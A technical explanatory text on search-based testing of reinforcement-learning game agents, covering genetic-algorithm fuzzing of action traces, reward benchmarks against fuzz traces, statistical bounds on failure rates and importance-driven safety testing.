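The simple and interval suites in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* do not depend on the agent under test, so testers can reuse them for other agents. Reuse saves a lot of work because developers often train many versions of an agent with different settings, and Betten and colleagues note that generating a suite for even one policy takes a lot of computation.

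Tests aimed at one agent may or may not be useful for others. In one experiment by Betten and colleagues, cases were chosen because a single policy failed them. About 88% of the 20 other policies also failed these cases in Space Invaders, but only about 25% did in Breakout. The Space Invaders figure may be high partly because those states are hard for any policy to survive, since most of the candidate cases in that game had no confirmed solution.

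Every agent fails the impossible tests in a shared suite, so these tests don't change how the agents rank, but they make the difference between agents look smaller. Suppose 20 of 100 tests are impossible, and one agent fails 30 tests while another fails 40. On the 80 solvable tests, the agents fail 10 and 20, so the second fails twice as often as the first. Over all 100 tests, it appears to fail only a third more often.

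If any agent passes a case, the tester can save that agent's sequence of actions with the test and reuse it as proof that the case is solvable. The proof holds for every later agent with the same available actions, provided the game is deterministic or its random draws are fixed.

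## Generating diverse action sequences by fuzzing

Testing how well an agent plays requires many starting points beyond the reference trace and an estimate of the reward achievable from each. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* gets both from fuzz traces, which a genetic algorithm generates from the reference trace.

### Breeding a population of traces

The algorithm starts with a population that contains only the reference action trace. The tester chooses the number of generations, g, and the population size, p. In each generation, the algorithm

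1. picks parents from the previous population, each with a probability proportional to its fitness;
2. creates p new action traces, called offspring, either by mutating one parent or, with a fixed crossover probability, by combining two;
3. plays the offspring in the game and calculates their fitness; and
4. saves the fittest one.

At the end, the algorithm returns the g saved traces. It saves only the best trace from each generation, because choosing the best g traces from the whole run might produce many near-copies of one good solution. Traces saved from successive generations can still be parent and child, in which case they may differ in only a few actions.

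Picking parents in proportion to fitness favors fitter traces only mildly. In a population of 50 with an average fitness of 2.5, a trace with a fitness of 4.5 has a 3.6% chance of being the next parent, while an average trace has a 2% chance. Mediocre traces therefore have many descendants, which helps variety but slows progress. The offspring replace the whole previous population, so a good trace can drop out of it, although the algorithm saves a copy of the fittest trace in each generation.

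### Crossover and mutation

For a crossover, the algorithm picks a random number i smaller than the length of either parent. The child gets the first i actions of one parent and everything after the i-th action of the other. Mario may be at different positions in the two parents after i actions. Suppose that after 100 actions he is at the edge of a pit in the first parent and has just landed beyond it in the second. A child that combines the first parent's first 100 actions with the rest of the second parent's trace has no jump for that pit, so Mario will probably fall in.

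Crossover has no effect in the first generation because both parents are the reference trace, so the child is an exact copy of it.

To mutate a trace, the algorithm draws a length x between 1 and a maximum effect size, picks one of four operators and applies it to a sequence of x actions. It then either stops, with a fixed probability, or draws a new x and mutates the result again. Insert, remove and change act at a random place in the trace, while append adds actions at the end. The table shows one example of each, with x = 1, for the reference trace of the strip game, ⟨step, jump, step, jump⟩.

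| Operator | New action trace | What happens on the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a step at the start | ⟨step, step, jump, step, jump⟩ | falls into the first pit |
| Remove the last jump | ⟨step, jump, step⟩ | stops safely at cell 4 |
| Change the third action | ⟨step, jump, jump, jump⟩ | falls into the second pit |
| Append a step | ⟨step, jump, step, jump, step⟩ | reaches the goal before the extra step |

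Neither these mutations nor any others can produce a new way of reaching the goal, because the strip has only one safe route. Fuzzing is useful only in a task that can be completed in more than one way. A Mario level can be completed in many ways, since Mario can take off a little earlier or later at most pits and can jump or run on open ground.

### The fitness function

The fitness of an action trace τ is a weighted sum of three terms:

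F(τ) = λ_cov · fc(τ) + λ_pos · r_pos(τ) + λ_neg · (1 − |r_neg(τ)|).

The coverage term, fc, is the number of states the trace visited that no earlier population had visited, divided by the largest such number in the current generation. r_pos is the sum of the trace's positive rewards, divided by the highest such sum in the generation. In Mario, it mainly measures how far the character got. r_neg is the matching ratio for negative rewards, which often reflect the time taken. Subtracting its absolute value from 1 gives faster traces a higher score.

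The 2022 experiments used the weights 2, 1.5 and 1, to focus on exploration. A trace with a coverage term of 0.5, a positive reward of 0.8 and a negative reward of 0.4 has a fitness of

2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 1 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.8,

out of a possible 4.5.

With these weights, the fittest trace of a generation does not have to complete the level. Suppose one trace reaches the goal by a familiar route, with a coverage term of 0.2, a positive reward of 1 and a negative reward of 0.9. Its fitness is 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 2.0. In a second trace, Mario dies halfway through the level after reaching more new states than in any other trace, and the values are 1, 0.5 and 0.8. Its fitness is 2 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 2.95, so the algorithm saves the second trace. An early death can even raise the third term, because Mario loses 25 points for dying but stops losing points to the clock.

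In their 2024 experiments, Tappler and colleagues kept all successful traces from every generation instead of only the fittest. They needed the traces as training examples, and a trace that ends in a pit would be a bad example. The same rule would make sense for testing, at least if the tester wants to claim that every fuzz trace solves the task.

The coverage term changes as the fuzzer makes progress. A route that earned a high score in generation 5 earns nothing for coverage in generation 6, because its states are no longer new. But two siblings that discover the same area in the same generation both get full credit. Because the algorithm divides by the best result in each generation, the pressure to explore also stays high when there is little left to find. If the best trace finds two new states and another finds one, their terms are 1 and 0.5, just as if they had found 200 and 100. (If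 no trace finds a new state, the formula divides zero by zero, so a program has to treat that case separately.)

### An error in the printed coverage formula

The coverage formula printed in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* contradicts this description. If C is the set of states that earlier populations visited and V is the set that the new trace visits, the printed formula counts

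|C \ V|,

which is the number of states in C but not in V. The number of newly visited states is the reverse, |V \ C|.

Suppose earlier populations have visited states 1 to 100 and a new trace visits states 90 to 120. The trace has found 20 new states, 101 to 120, but the printed formula gives 89 because it counts the old states that the trace did not visit, 1 to 89.

This would guide a fuzzer poorly. A trace in which the agent died at once and visited only state 1 would score 99, more than the trace that found 20 new states. Later in the run, the term would hardly distinguish between traces. If earlier populations had visited 10,000 states and each trace visited at most 300, each would miss at least 9,700, and all the normalized scores would lie between 0.97 and 1.

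The error may be only in the printed formula. The paper's text refers to newly visited states, and Tappler and colleagues, who reused the 2022 implementation in 2024, describe the term as the number of new states that a trace explores. These descriptions indicate what was intended, not necessarily what the program calculated. Anyone who reuses the fuzzer can check this in the code for the later experiments, which is public under the MIT license according to *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). A new implementation should use |V \ C|.

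### Settings and cost

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers ran the fuzzer for 50 generations with a population of 50, producing 2,500 offspring. The crossover probability was 0.25, so about three quarters of the offspring came from mutation. The probability of stopping after each mutation was 0.2, and the maximum effect size was 15.

These numbers allow fairly large changes. A mutated trace goes through an average of five mutations (1/0.2) of eight actions each, so the operators insert, remove, change or append about 40 actions. A run through level 1-1 takes roughly 300 actions. If the four operators are equally likely, about ten of the 40 are appended actions, which have no effect if the episode ends before they run.

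The researchers computed separate fuzz traces for each agent's action set, so the traces can include moves that the reference trace does not use. Fuzzing took a few hours on a standard laptop.

The 2024 experiments used a population of 100 for 50 generations, or 5,000 runs per task. The table shows the average fuzzing time for each task next to the time for ordinary training.

| Task | Fuzzing (seconds) | Fuzzing (minutes) | Share of ordinary training time |
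|---|---|---|---|
| Mario 1-1 | 5,566.08 | 93 | 6.1% |
| Mario 1-2 | 5,554.94 | 93 | 2.8% |
| Mario 1-3 | 3,016.59 | 50 | 19.7% |
| Mario 1-4 | 7,026.72 | 117 | 14.2% |
| DistShift1 | 149.38 | 2.5 | 1.5% |
| LavaCrossingS9N1 | 211.06 | 3.5 | 3.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 386.33 | 6.4 | 0.5% |
| ThreeRoomsLava | 1,221.98 | 20 | 2.5% |

Tappler and colleagues write that fuzzing a Mario level took at most 2.7 hours, but their highest measured average is 1.95 hours, for level 1-4. Both figures can be right if 2.7 hours was the slowest single run. With either figure, fuzzing takes much less time than training. It takes far longer than the depth-first search that finds the seed, about 700 times as long on level 1-1.

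Testers could reduce the waiting time by running the traces in one generation in parallel, since they don't depend on each other. A simulator that can save its state would also let the fuzzer skip the part of each trace before the first change.

The 5,000 runs amount to one run per offspring, so the fitness of a trace depends on a single attempt. In a game with chance, this favours lucky traces. Suppose that every offspring in a population of 50 has a 10% chance of reaching the goal. The probability that at least one succeeds is 99.5%, and that one may well be the fittest of its generation, although it would fail in nine out of ten replays. Rerunning the best few candidates of each generation before choosing one would remove most of these flukes with few extra runs.

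### What a fixed sequence can reach

Inserting a single action delays every action after it. If the fuzzer inserts eight running moves on flat ground, Mario reaches the next pit eight actions before the jump meant for it and runs in. Removing actions makes him jump too early. Changing an action does not affect the timing of later ones, but Mario may be in a different place or moving at a different speed when he performs them.

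An early mutation can ruin more of the trace than a late one, so variety is harder to find near the start of a level than near the end. About 79% of mutated offspring keep their parent's first 20 actions unchanged, assuming the 2022 settings, a 300-action trace and four equally likely operators. Early changes can build up over the generations, but only in traces that also get past every later obstacle or score well even though the agent dies. A tester who wants varied starting points early in the level could mutate that part of the trace more often.

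Chance is a more fundamental problem, because a fuzz trace, like a replayed reference trace, cannot react to it. In an example game, a machine throws ten balls, each to the left or right with equal probability, and the player has to move to the correct side. A simple policy that watches the ball catches all ten, but any fixed sequence of moves does so with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about once in a thousand runs. The fuzzer would produce about five perfect games in 5,000 runs, but breeding from them would be useless, since the balls fly differently in the next run. If a new part of the game opened only after ten catches, the fuzz traces would hardly ever start an agent there, although a good agent would reach it in every game.

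Fixed sequences work well enough for Mario because the game responds in much the same way each time. They are poorly suited to exploring a task like driving in traffic, where the right action depends on what other drivers do.

The results also depend on how the fuzzer distinguishes states. If a state includes the game clock, almost every moment that differs from earlier runs counts as new. A trace in which Mario waits for a second at the start could then earn credit for a whole level of new states, because he reaches each position later. If a state is only Mario's horizontal position, a reference trace that runs through the level already covers nearly every state, and later traces earn almost no credit for exploring. An intermediate definition, such as position, height and speed in coarse steps, would reward differences that matter to an agent. The best definition for fuzzing may therefore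 not be the best one for the search, which only needs to detect when it has returned to a state it has already visited.

Betten and colleagues generated candidate tests with MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that measures coverage with Gaussian mixture models (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*). These models represent the states seen so far as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and a state far from every cloud counts as more novel than one near the centre of a cloud. MDPFuzz therefore does not need to decide whether two states are the same, which makes it better suited to continuous quantities such as speed, where two states are almost never identical.

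### The influence of the seed

The fuzzer has much less searching to do when it starts from a complete solution, because mutations of a working trace already contain a suitable action for most of the obstacles. If random play survived each of 12 boundary states on the first Mario level with probability 1/2, it would get past all of them about once in 4,096 attempts, so a fuzzer that started from random play and had 2,500 runs might well have no success in its first attempts.

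However, every fuzz trace descends from the same seed, so the traces tend to stay near its route. A trace explores a different route only if a mutation gets Mario onto it and the old actions, which were meant for the seed's route, keep him alive there. Such detours are unlikely, even though the high weight on coverage encourages them.

Starting the fuzzer from several different seed traces would help, for example human demonstrations alongside the trace from the search. With one trace for each known route, the first population would cover all of them, and crossover could produce new traces in the first generation. Tappler and colleagues also warn that randomness heavily influences the fuzzing. Two runs from the same seed trace may therefore produce quite different sets of traces, and a tester who runs the fuzzer only once cannot tell how much the results depend on chance.

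### Fuzzing policies instead of traces

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* ends with a plan to try fuzzing policies instead of traces, but gives no details. On the strip, a policy could be a list with one action for each cell, such as "step from 0, jump from 1, step from 3, jump from 4". Fuzzing such a policy is attractive because changing the action for cell 3 would not change the choice at cell 4, whatever happened in between. A mutated policy could also catch the balls in the example above.

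Mario has too many states for a list of this kind. The fuzzer could instead mutate the weights of a neural network, but changing one weight can alter the agent's behaviour in many states, including ones where it played well. The fuzzer would also need a competent policy as its seed, which takes far longer to obtain than a trace. An easier compromise might be to mutate short rules, such as "jump when a pit is close", but someone would have to write them for each task. Tappler and colleagues were still fuzzing action sequences two years later.

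## Comparing the agent's reward with that of the fuzz traces

A score of 700 points in a Mario level could be close to the best possible result or far below it. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses the fuzz traces as a benchmark. If action sequences produced by mutation earn 1,000 points from the same starting point, the agent could have scored higher.

Researchers who trained agents on Atari games already had this problem. To put scores from different games on one scale, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, counted a random player's score as 0% and a human's as 100%:

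(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" introduced the double deep Q-network, the type of agent used in the Mario experiments. In the game Asterix, the random player scored 210, the human 8,503 and the double deep Q-network 15,150, which is 180% on a scale where the random score is 0% and the human score is 100%. The human score is a useful reference point but not a maximum, and the same is true of the fuzz traces' reward.

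### Comparing from the start of the level

Algorithm 2 is the simpler of the two performance tests in the 2022 paper. It runs every fuzz trace n_ep times from the start of the task, runs the agent for n_ep episodes from the same point, and returns the average accumulated reward for the fuzz traces and for the agent.

The 2022 experiments saved 50 fuzz traces and set n_ep to 10, so the traces' average comes from 500 runs and the agent's from only ten. If an agent finishes half of its games with 1,000 points and dies in the other half with 400, its true average is 700, but the average of ten games has a standard error of about 95 points.

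Playing each trace ten times also exposes those that the fuzzer saved because of one lucky run.

### Comparing from many points along the traces

Algorithm 2 tests the agent only on its own usual route. Algorithm 3 uses the fuzz traces to put it in many other states. It begins with a short prefix length, pl, and carries out n_test tests. In each test, it

1. picks a fuzz trace at random, plays its first pl actions and adds up the reward so far, R⁻;
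2. plays the rest of the trace n_ep times from the state it has reached and averages the reward;
3. lets the agent play n_ep times from the same state until the episode ends and averages its reward; and
4. adds R⁻ to both averages.

The algorithm then averages the results of the n_test tests, increases the prefix length pl by the step width w and repeats the process. It stops when fewer than n_test traces have at least pl actions.

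In the 2022 experiments, n_test and n_ep were both 10 and w was 20. Each prefix length (20, 40, 60 and so on) therefore required 100 episodes with the agent and 100 with the fuzz traces. A level of 300 actions has 15 prefix lengths, so it required 3,000 episodes in total.

Algorithm 3 starts the agent and the trace from the same state, so both have the same part of the level left to play. This is a strength of the comparison. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on evaluating agents in Atari games, warns that scores from different starting states are not comparable. For example, a player can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not in one that starts near the end.

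The one difference in their conditions is that the agent has to play until it reaches a terminal state, while a trace stops when it runs out of actions. A trace that ends in front of a pipe therefore keeps its points, whereas an agent stuck at the same pipe keeps losing points as time passes and eventually loses a life.

### The results of 2022

The table summarizes how the Mario agents did against the fuzz traces under Algorithm 3.

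| Level and reward scheme | Training episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1, normal rewards | 20,000 | no agent came close to the traces |
| 1-1, normal rewards | 80,000 | at short prefixes, only the 2-moves agent beat the traces |
| 1-1, sparse rewards | 20,000 and 40,000 | agents came close only beyond prefix length 280 |
| 1-2, normal rewards | up to 80,000 | agents came close only very late in the level |

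On level 1-1, the basic agent gained little from the additional training. The researchers suggest that a larger action set may make an agent less robust, and that the basic agent did worse in particular because it can run left, which lets it reach more states. But on level 1-2, the basic agent did about as well as the others. Since each result seems to come from a single trained network, the explanation remains a guess.

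The test was harder for the agents trained with sparse rewards, in a way the table does not show. The researchers scored them with the normal reward scheme, reasoning that an agent that has learned the task should do well under either. But the sparse scheme also rewarded defeating enemies and picking up power-ups, which earn nothing under the normal scheme, so an agent that had learned to take detours for them would lose points for the extra time. The researchers also stopped training these agents at 40,000 episodes because the second 20,000 had made little difference. Nobody knows whether they would have caught up by 80,000, as the 2-moves agent with normal rewards did.

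On level 1-2, the 2-moves agent did better after 40,000 episodes than after 80,000. A developer might want to keep the earlier version, but should test it again first. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* points out that the best score seen during training is a biased estimate, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably high partly by chance.

### Why the gap closes towards the end

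Agents approach the traces at long prefixes partly because of how Algorithm 3 calculates the scores. Suppose that a trace earns T points in total and that the agent earns a share q of what the trace earns after the handover. The agent's score is then

R⁻ + q(T − R⁻),

and it trails the trace by (1 − q)(T − R⁻). The table shows the result for T = 1,000 and q = 0.5.

| | Prefix worth 200 | Prefix worth 800 |
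|---|---|---|
| Trace's score | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent's score | 600 | 900 |
| Agent's score as a share of the trace's | 60% | 90% |
| Trace's reward after the handover | 800 | 200 |
| Agent's reward after the handover | 400 | 100 |
| Agent's share after the handover | 50% | 50% |

The agent plays equally badly in both columns. The gap in points shrinks because there is less reward left to win, and adding R⁻ to both sides does not change that gap. But adding R⁻ makes the agent's total look respectable, since the trace collected most of it.

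An agent that dies immediately after taking over can still have a total reward close to the trace's. If a trace earns 4 points with each of 300 actions, its total is 1,200. An agent that takes over after 280 actions and dies at once, losing 25 points, scores 1,120 − 25 = 1,095, or 91% of the trace's total. The sparse-reward agents' good results beyond prefix length 280 are therefore almost no evidence that they play well there.

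Long prefixes also carry the agent past most of the dangers. If it survives each of 12 boundary states with probability 0.8, it reaches the goal in about 7% of games from the start of the level (0.8¹²), but in 80% when one boundary state is left. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this for level 1-2, where the prefixes had passed several dangerous places by the time the agents' reward came close to that of the fuzz traces. A rising curve may even hide a weakness late in the level. In the safety tests, the right-complex agent had the fewest problems at the early boundary states.

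The set of traces also changes as pl grows, because only traces with at least pl actions can supply the prefix. Those that finish the level quickly drop out first. Algorithm 3 can also pick the same trace more than once. When only ten traces are long enough, ten random picks will include between six and seven different traces on average, so the last points of the curve depend on very few routes.

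Another problem is that the pseudocode measures a trace's length by the number of actions on its list. If Mario dies after 150 actions, the list may still contain another 150 that never ran. Unless the program removes these, it will treat the trace as long enough for a 200-action prefix. The test would then begin after the episode had ended, and the agent and the fuzz traces would both score R⁻.

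### What it means to beat the traces

Because the fuzzer selected for exploration as well as reward, some of the saved traces may not finish the level, and their average reward can be easy to beat. Suppose that seven of ten traces finish with 1,200 points and the other three end in death with 500. The average is 990, so an agent that always scores 1,000 beats it, although it earns a sixth less than any trace that finished.

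The comparison is more informative when the agent earns less than the traces. In a deterministic game, a trace that earns 400 points after the handover proves that 400 points were available from that state, so an agent that earns 200 missed at least 200. The reference trace gives the same kind of proof in a safety test. The proof holds for each trace separately, so comparing the agent with the best trace from each state will reveal larger shortfalls than comparing it with the average.

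The proof is weaker when the environment is random, because a fixed sequence of actions cannot react to unexpected events. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* measured this effect by comparing a deep Q-network (DQN) with the Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of actions and repeats it. Both played five Atari games, first in the ordinary deterministic versions and then with "sticky actions", where the game ignores the player's new action 25% of the time and repeats the previous one. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training.

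| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Space Invaders, the DQN scored less than half as much as the Brute without sticky actions and more than four times as much with them, although the DQN's own score hardly changed. A tester who used the Brute as the benchmark would have called the same kind of agent poor in one version of the game and excellent in the other. The benchmark can also be weak without randomness, as in Beam Rider, where the Brute's search did not find a good way to play. Beating a set of traces is therefore impressive only if the traces score well and reliably. Testers can check this in the runs that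 Algorithm 3 already makes by counting the traces that reach the goal and measuring how much their rewards vary between repetitions.

When Tappler and colleagues returned to the method in 2024, they used fuzz traces as training examples and no longer measured agents against them. Instead, they compared the accumulated rewards of differently trained agents on the same level. This comparison shows which agent is better, but not whether any of them performs well.

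### Reporting the reward after the handover

Leaving R⁻ out of both scores would make the results much easier to interpret. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) set a precedent in Atari research by introducing "human starts", in which an agent takes over at 100 random points in a professional player's games and is scored only on the points it wins from then on. A random player starts from the same states to provide a lower benchmark.

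Van Hasselt and colleagues used this test because an agent that always starts in the same place could simply memorize a sequence of actions. Across 49 games, the median score of the older DQN was 93.5% of the human level from the usual starts but 47.5% from human starts. Their double DQN fell less, from 114.7% to 88.4%. (The games from human starts could also last up to 30 minutes instead of 5, so the new starting points may not explain the whole drop.)

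In their experiments with agents that take over from one another, Lan and colleagues measured the reward over the next 500 steps for both the agent that took over and the one that had been in control, and they separated successes from failures. When SAC agents took over a humanoid body from other SAC agents and stayed upright, they earned an average of 2,733, almost the same as the original agents' 2,743. When they fell, they earned 319, compared with 2,829 for the original agents. The agents that took over therefore played either very well or very badly, but with a failure rate of 38%, their overall average would be roughly 1,800, which could be mistaken for mediocre play throughout. The original agent is also a fairer benchmark than a fuzz trace, because it can react to chance events.

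For Mario, a similar report would give, for each prefix length, the rewards of the agent and the traces after the handover, the share of runs in which each reached the goal, and the number of different traces used. Leaving out traces in which Mario dies and using the same traces at every prefix length would also help, because the curves would then show changes in the agent's play and not in the choice of traces.

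Percentages can mislead even when they cover only the reward earned after the handover. Close to the goal, a trace may have only a few points left to earn, so a tiny difference can produce a huge percentage. The Atari scale has the same weakness. In Video Pinball, the random player scored 16,257 and the human only 17,298, so the double DQN's 70,009 points are more than 5,000% of the human level on that scale. Differences in points avoid this problem.

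Some tasks have a clear enough goal that they don't need a reward benchmark. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, a simulated self-driving car failed a run if it collided or did not reach its destination within 200 steps. Such a deadline detects an agent that stands still, which a pure safety test does not, but it treats an agent that arrives at the last moment the same as one that arrives early.

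### Whether high reward implies safety

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* also examines whether the agents with the highest reward are the safest. Across all agents, four stages of training and all the safety suites, the correlation between failure rate and average reward was −0.7. A correlation of −1 means the failure rate falls in a straight line as reward rises, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The paper concludes that high reward often implies few failures.

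This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Training tends to raise reward and reduce failures, so a comparison that mixes barely trained and well-trained agents will show a negative correlation even if reward doesn't help predict failures among equally trained agents. The following invented numbers illustrate this.

| Agent | Reward, little training | Failure rate, little training | Reward, much training | Failure rate, much training |
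|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 40% | 800 | 10% |
| B | 400 | 50% | 900 | 20% |
| C | 500 | 60% | 1,000 | 30% |

At either stage, the agent with the highest reward is the least safe. Yet the correlation across all six results is −0.69, almost exactly the figure in the paper. A developer choosing between agents with similar training needs the correlation within each stage, which the paper does not report.

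The results at each stage were mixed. After 20,000 episodes on level 1-1, the basic agent was the safest in the simple suite but earned the least reward. The paper doesn't explain this, but an agent that barely moves could produce this result, since it can survive a 40-step test without making progress. After 80,000 episodes, the 2-moves agent was both the safest and the one with the most reward, as it was on level 1-2. The agents with sparse rewards ranked in the same order by safety as by reward.

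The two are bound to be connected to some extent, because death reduces the reward. The 2022 experiments used a penalty of 25 points, compared with the standard 15 given in *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the documentation of a widely used Mario environment. But an early death lowers the reward mainly through lost progress. At 4 points per action, an agent that dies halfway through a 300-action level misses 600 points, while one that dies at the last obstacle loses little more than the penalty. A high average reward is therefore decent evidence that an agent survives the early dangers, but weak evidence that it survives the later ones.

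The researchers suspect that the penalty was too small to make the right-complex agent play safely, and suggest that their tests can expose such flaws in a reward scheme. A larger penalty might help, but the experiment with sparse rewards suggests that it is not enough by itself. In that experiment, the penalty for dying was relatively larger, yet most agents became less safe.

In the 2024 experiments, an agent could do well on reward but poorly on safety, or the reverse. On level 1-4, an ordinarily trained agent earned a good reward but failed some of the safety tests, and further training sometimes made it less safe, even though it lost points for every death. The retrained agents on level 1-3, described earlier, passed the safety tests but earned little reward.

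## What a passed test suite shows

An agent that passes every test may still be dangerous. The testers may have run each test too few times to see a rare failure, or the agent may fail in a state that no test visits. More repetitions can reveal rare failures but not failures in unvisited states.

### How many clean runs are enough

With the ten repetitions that Tappler and colleagues used in 2022, testers would miss a 10% failure rate with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. To find out how high the failure rate p could still be after n clean runs, a tester looks for the rate at which n clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

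(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other machines, gives 3/n as an approximation of this bound for n runs.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
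| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The last two rows come from *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025), which presents a tool that calculates how many times to repeat a test of a program that involves chance. The tool was tried on an agent that crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. The agent was allowed to take more than 100 steps in at most one run in 1,000, but it did so in about two in 1,000. The tool, which repeats the test up to 2,995 times, detected this in 99% of attempts.

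The tool is too strict because it stops and reports a bug at the first failure. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs meets a limit of 1%, but it has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs.

When k of n runs fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for customers who can run a supplier's agent but not inspect it. It also counts a run as failed if the agent stays safe but doesn't do its job.

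The bound helps interpret the inconsistent result at boundary state 11 in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, where one run of the simple suite failed but the larger suite, which repeated the same test case, found no failures. If the agent's true failure rate in that test was 10%, there is a 0.65 × 0.35, or about 23%, chance that one batch of ten runs has a failure and the next has none, so the result is unremarkable. Pooling the batches gives one failure in 20 runs and an upper bound of about 22%, which is more useful than reporting that only one suite found a fault.

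Pooling runs from different test cases is riskier. Suppose an agent passes all ten runs at each of 12 boundary states. The 120 clean runs give an upper bound of about 2.5% on its average failure rate over the suite. But the agent could still fail 25% of the time at one state and never at the others. Its average failure rate would be about 2.1%, and it would pass the whole suite with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. A developer who wants to rule out a high failure rate at any single state needs enough runs at every state.

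These calculations also assume that the runs are independent, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode. If a tester uses the same random seed ten times, they repeat one run ten times. If the game and the agent are both deterministic, one run is enough.

Some failures are too rare for any of this to be practical. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot policy that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs, or roughly one in 2,800. The paper proposes importance sampling, in which the tester uses dangerous situations more often than they normally occur and gives each failure a correspondingly smaller weight. If icy ground is ten times as common in the tests as in normal use, a failure on ice counts as a tenth of a failure.

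Tests at boundary states focus on dangerous situations, and their results are not weighted to correct for this, so their failure rates do not show how often the agent would fail in ordinary games. Even weighting could not correct for situations that the tester never tries.

### Hazards that the trace does not pass

Zolfagharian and colleagues object that a single reference trace may miss some hazards. This objection is serious because an agent may meet those hazards in most of its games.

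Suppose that after ten actions a path forks into a tunnel and a bridge, which both lead to the goal, with no way to cross between them. The search tries the tunnel first, backs out of two pits and reaches the goal without exploring the bridge. The agent handles the tunnel perfectly, but it takes the bridge in 95% of its games and falls off in 20% of those crossings. It therefore dies in 19% of its ordinary games, yet it passes every test in the simple suite, even if the testers repeat each one 10,000 times.

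Ten ordinary games from the start would include at least one death with probability 0.88. Boundary tests should therefore supplement ordinary evaluation. Conversely, an agent that handles the bridge perfectly but not the tunnel could fail every test yet rarely die in practice.

The tests can miss hazards even along the reference trace's route, because the search does not label every boundary state. On Mario level 1-3, the retrained agent failed at a point that no test covered.

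Several changes to the tests would help:

- **More traces.** The tester can block the tunnel and run the search again. If a level has ten such forks, two traces can cover all 20 branches, one by taking every tunnel and the other by taking every bridge. A hazard may depend on a combination of choices, for example if the agent leaves one bridge too fast for the next. There are 1,024 complete routes, but six well-chosen traces can cover every pair of choices.
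- **The agent's own games.** These are probably the most useful addition, because they follow the routes that the agent prefers. The tester would still have to try other actions along the way to find the boundary states.
- **Interval tests.** If the first boundary state in the tunnel is 16 actions from the start, an interval of two begins no earlier than action 14, when the agent is already in the tunnel. An interval of six starts at the fork, so the agent can turn onto the bridge. The test would have to be long enough for it to reach the dangerous part.
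- **Random actions.** These mostly reveal hazards that are one mistake away. With two actions and a 1% chance of a random choice at each step, the chance of two particular wrong moves in a row is only one in 40,000. No random action can take the agent from the tunnel to the bridge.
- **Fuzz traces.** The performance tests on a 300-action level already include 1,500 episodes in which the agent plays on from many points. Testers could count the deaths in these episodes without running anything new, although some would start from losing positions. The fuzz traces also tend to stay close to the original route.

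Even with all these changes, the testers would need a description of the whole task to know which hazards they had missed.

### Importance-driven testing

Pranger and colleagues' 2024 method can prove an agent safe or unsafe from a given state without observing the agent's choice in every state. It uses a complete MDP of the task and a required level of safety, δ, such as a 95% chance of avoiding a collision.

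For every state s, it calculates two estimates of the probability that the agent will stay safe for the next n steps. The optimistic estimate assumes that the agent makes the safest possible choice wherever the tester has not yet looked, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the most dangerous one. The optimistic estimate for taking action a in state s is

e_opt(s, a, n) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · e_opt(s′, n − 1),

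where the sum runs over all next states s′. The optimistic estimate for the state itself is the highest of these values among the actions still in the model. The pessimistic estimate, e_pes, uses the lowest value at every step instead. Software for probabilistic model checking, which calculates such probabilities over all possible runs of a model, does the work. The method then repeats four steps:

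1. It calculates both estimates for every state.
2. It marks a state as safe if e_pes is at least δ, and as unsafe if e_opt is below δ.
3. It stops if the two estimates are nearly equal in every state. Otherwise, it ranks the states by how much the choice of action there changes the optimistic estimate.
4. It checks which actions the agent chooses in the highest-ranked states and deletes the alternatives from the model.

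Each deletion can only raise the pessimistic estimates and lower the optimistic ones. If the tester checks every state, only the agent's choices remain and the estimates match, so the procedure always ends.

It often ends much sooner. On the strip with reliable jumps and pits at cells 2 and 5, the best policy always survives and the worst always dies, so the optimistic estimate for cells 0, 1, 3 and 4 starts at 1 and the pessimistic estimate at 0. If the tester checks cell 4 first and finds that the agent steps into the pit, the optimistic estimate there drops to 0. Every route to the goal passes through cell 4, so the estimate also drops to 0 in the other three cells, and one check has proved that the agent dies wherever it starts. Proving that a perfect agent is safe takes four checks, one for each cell. Adding a thousand cells of flat ground between the pits would not require more checks,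 because no choice on flat ground is fatal.

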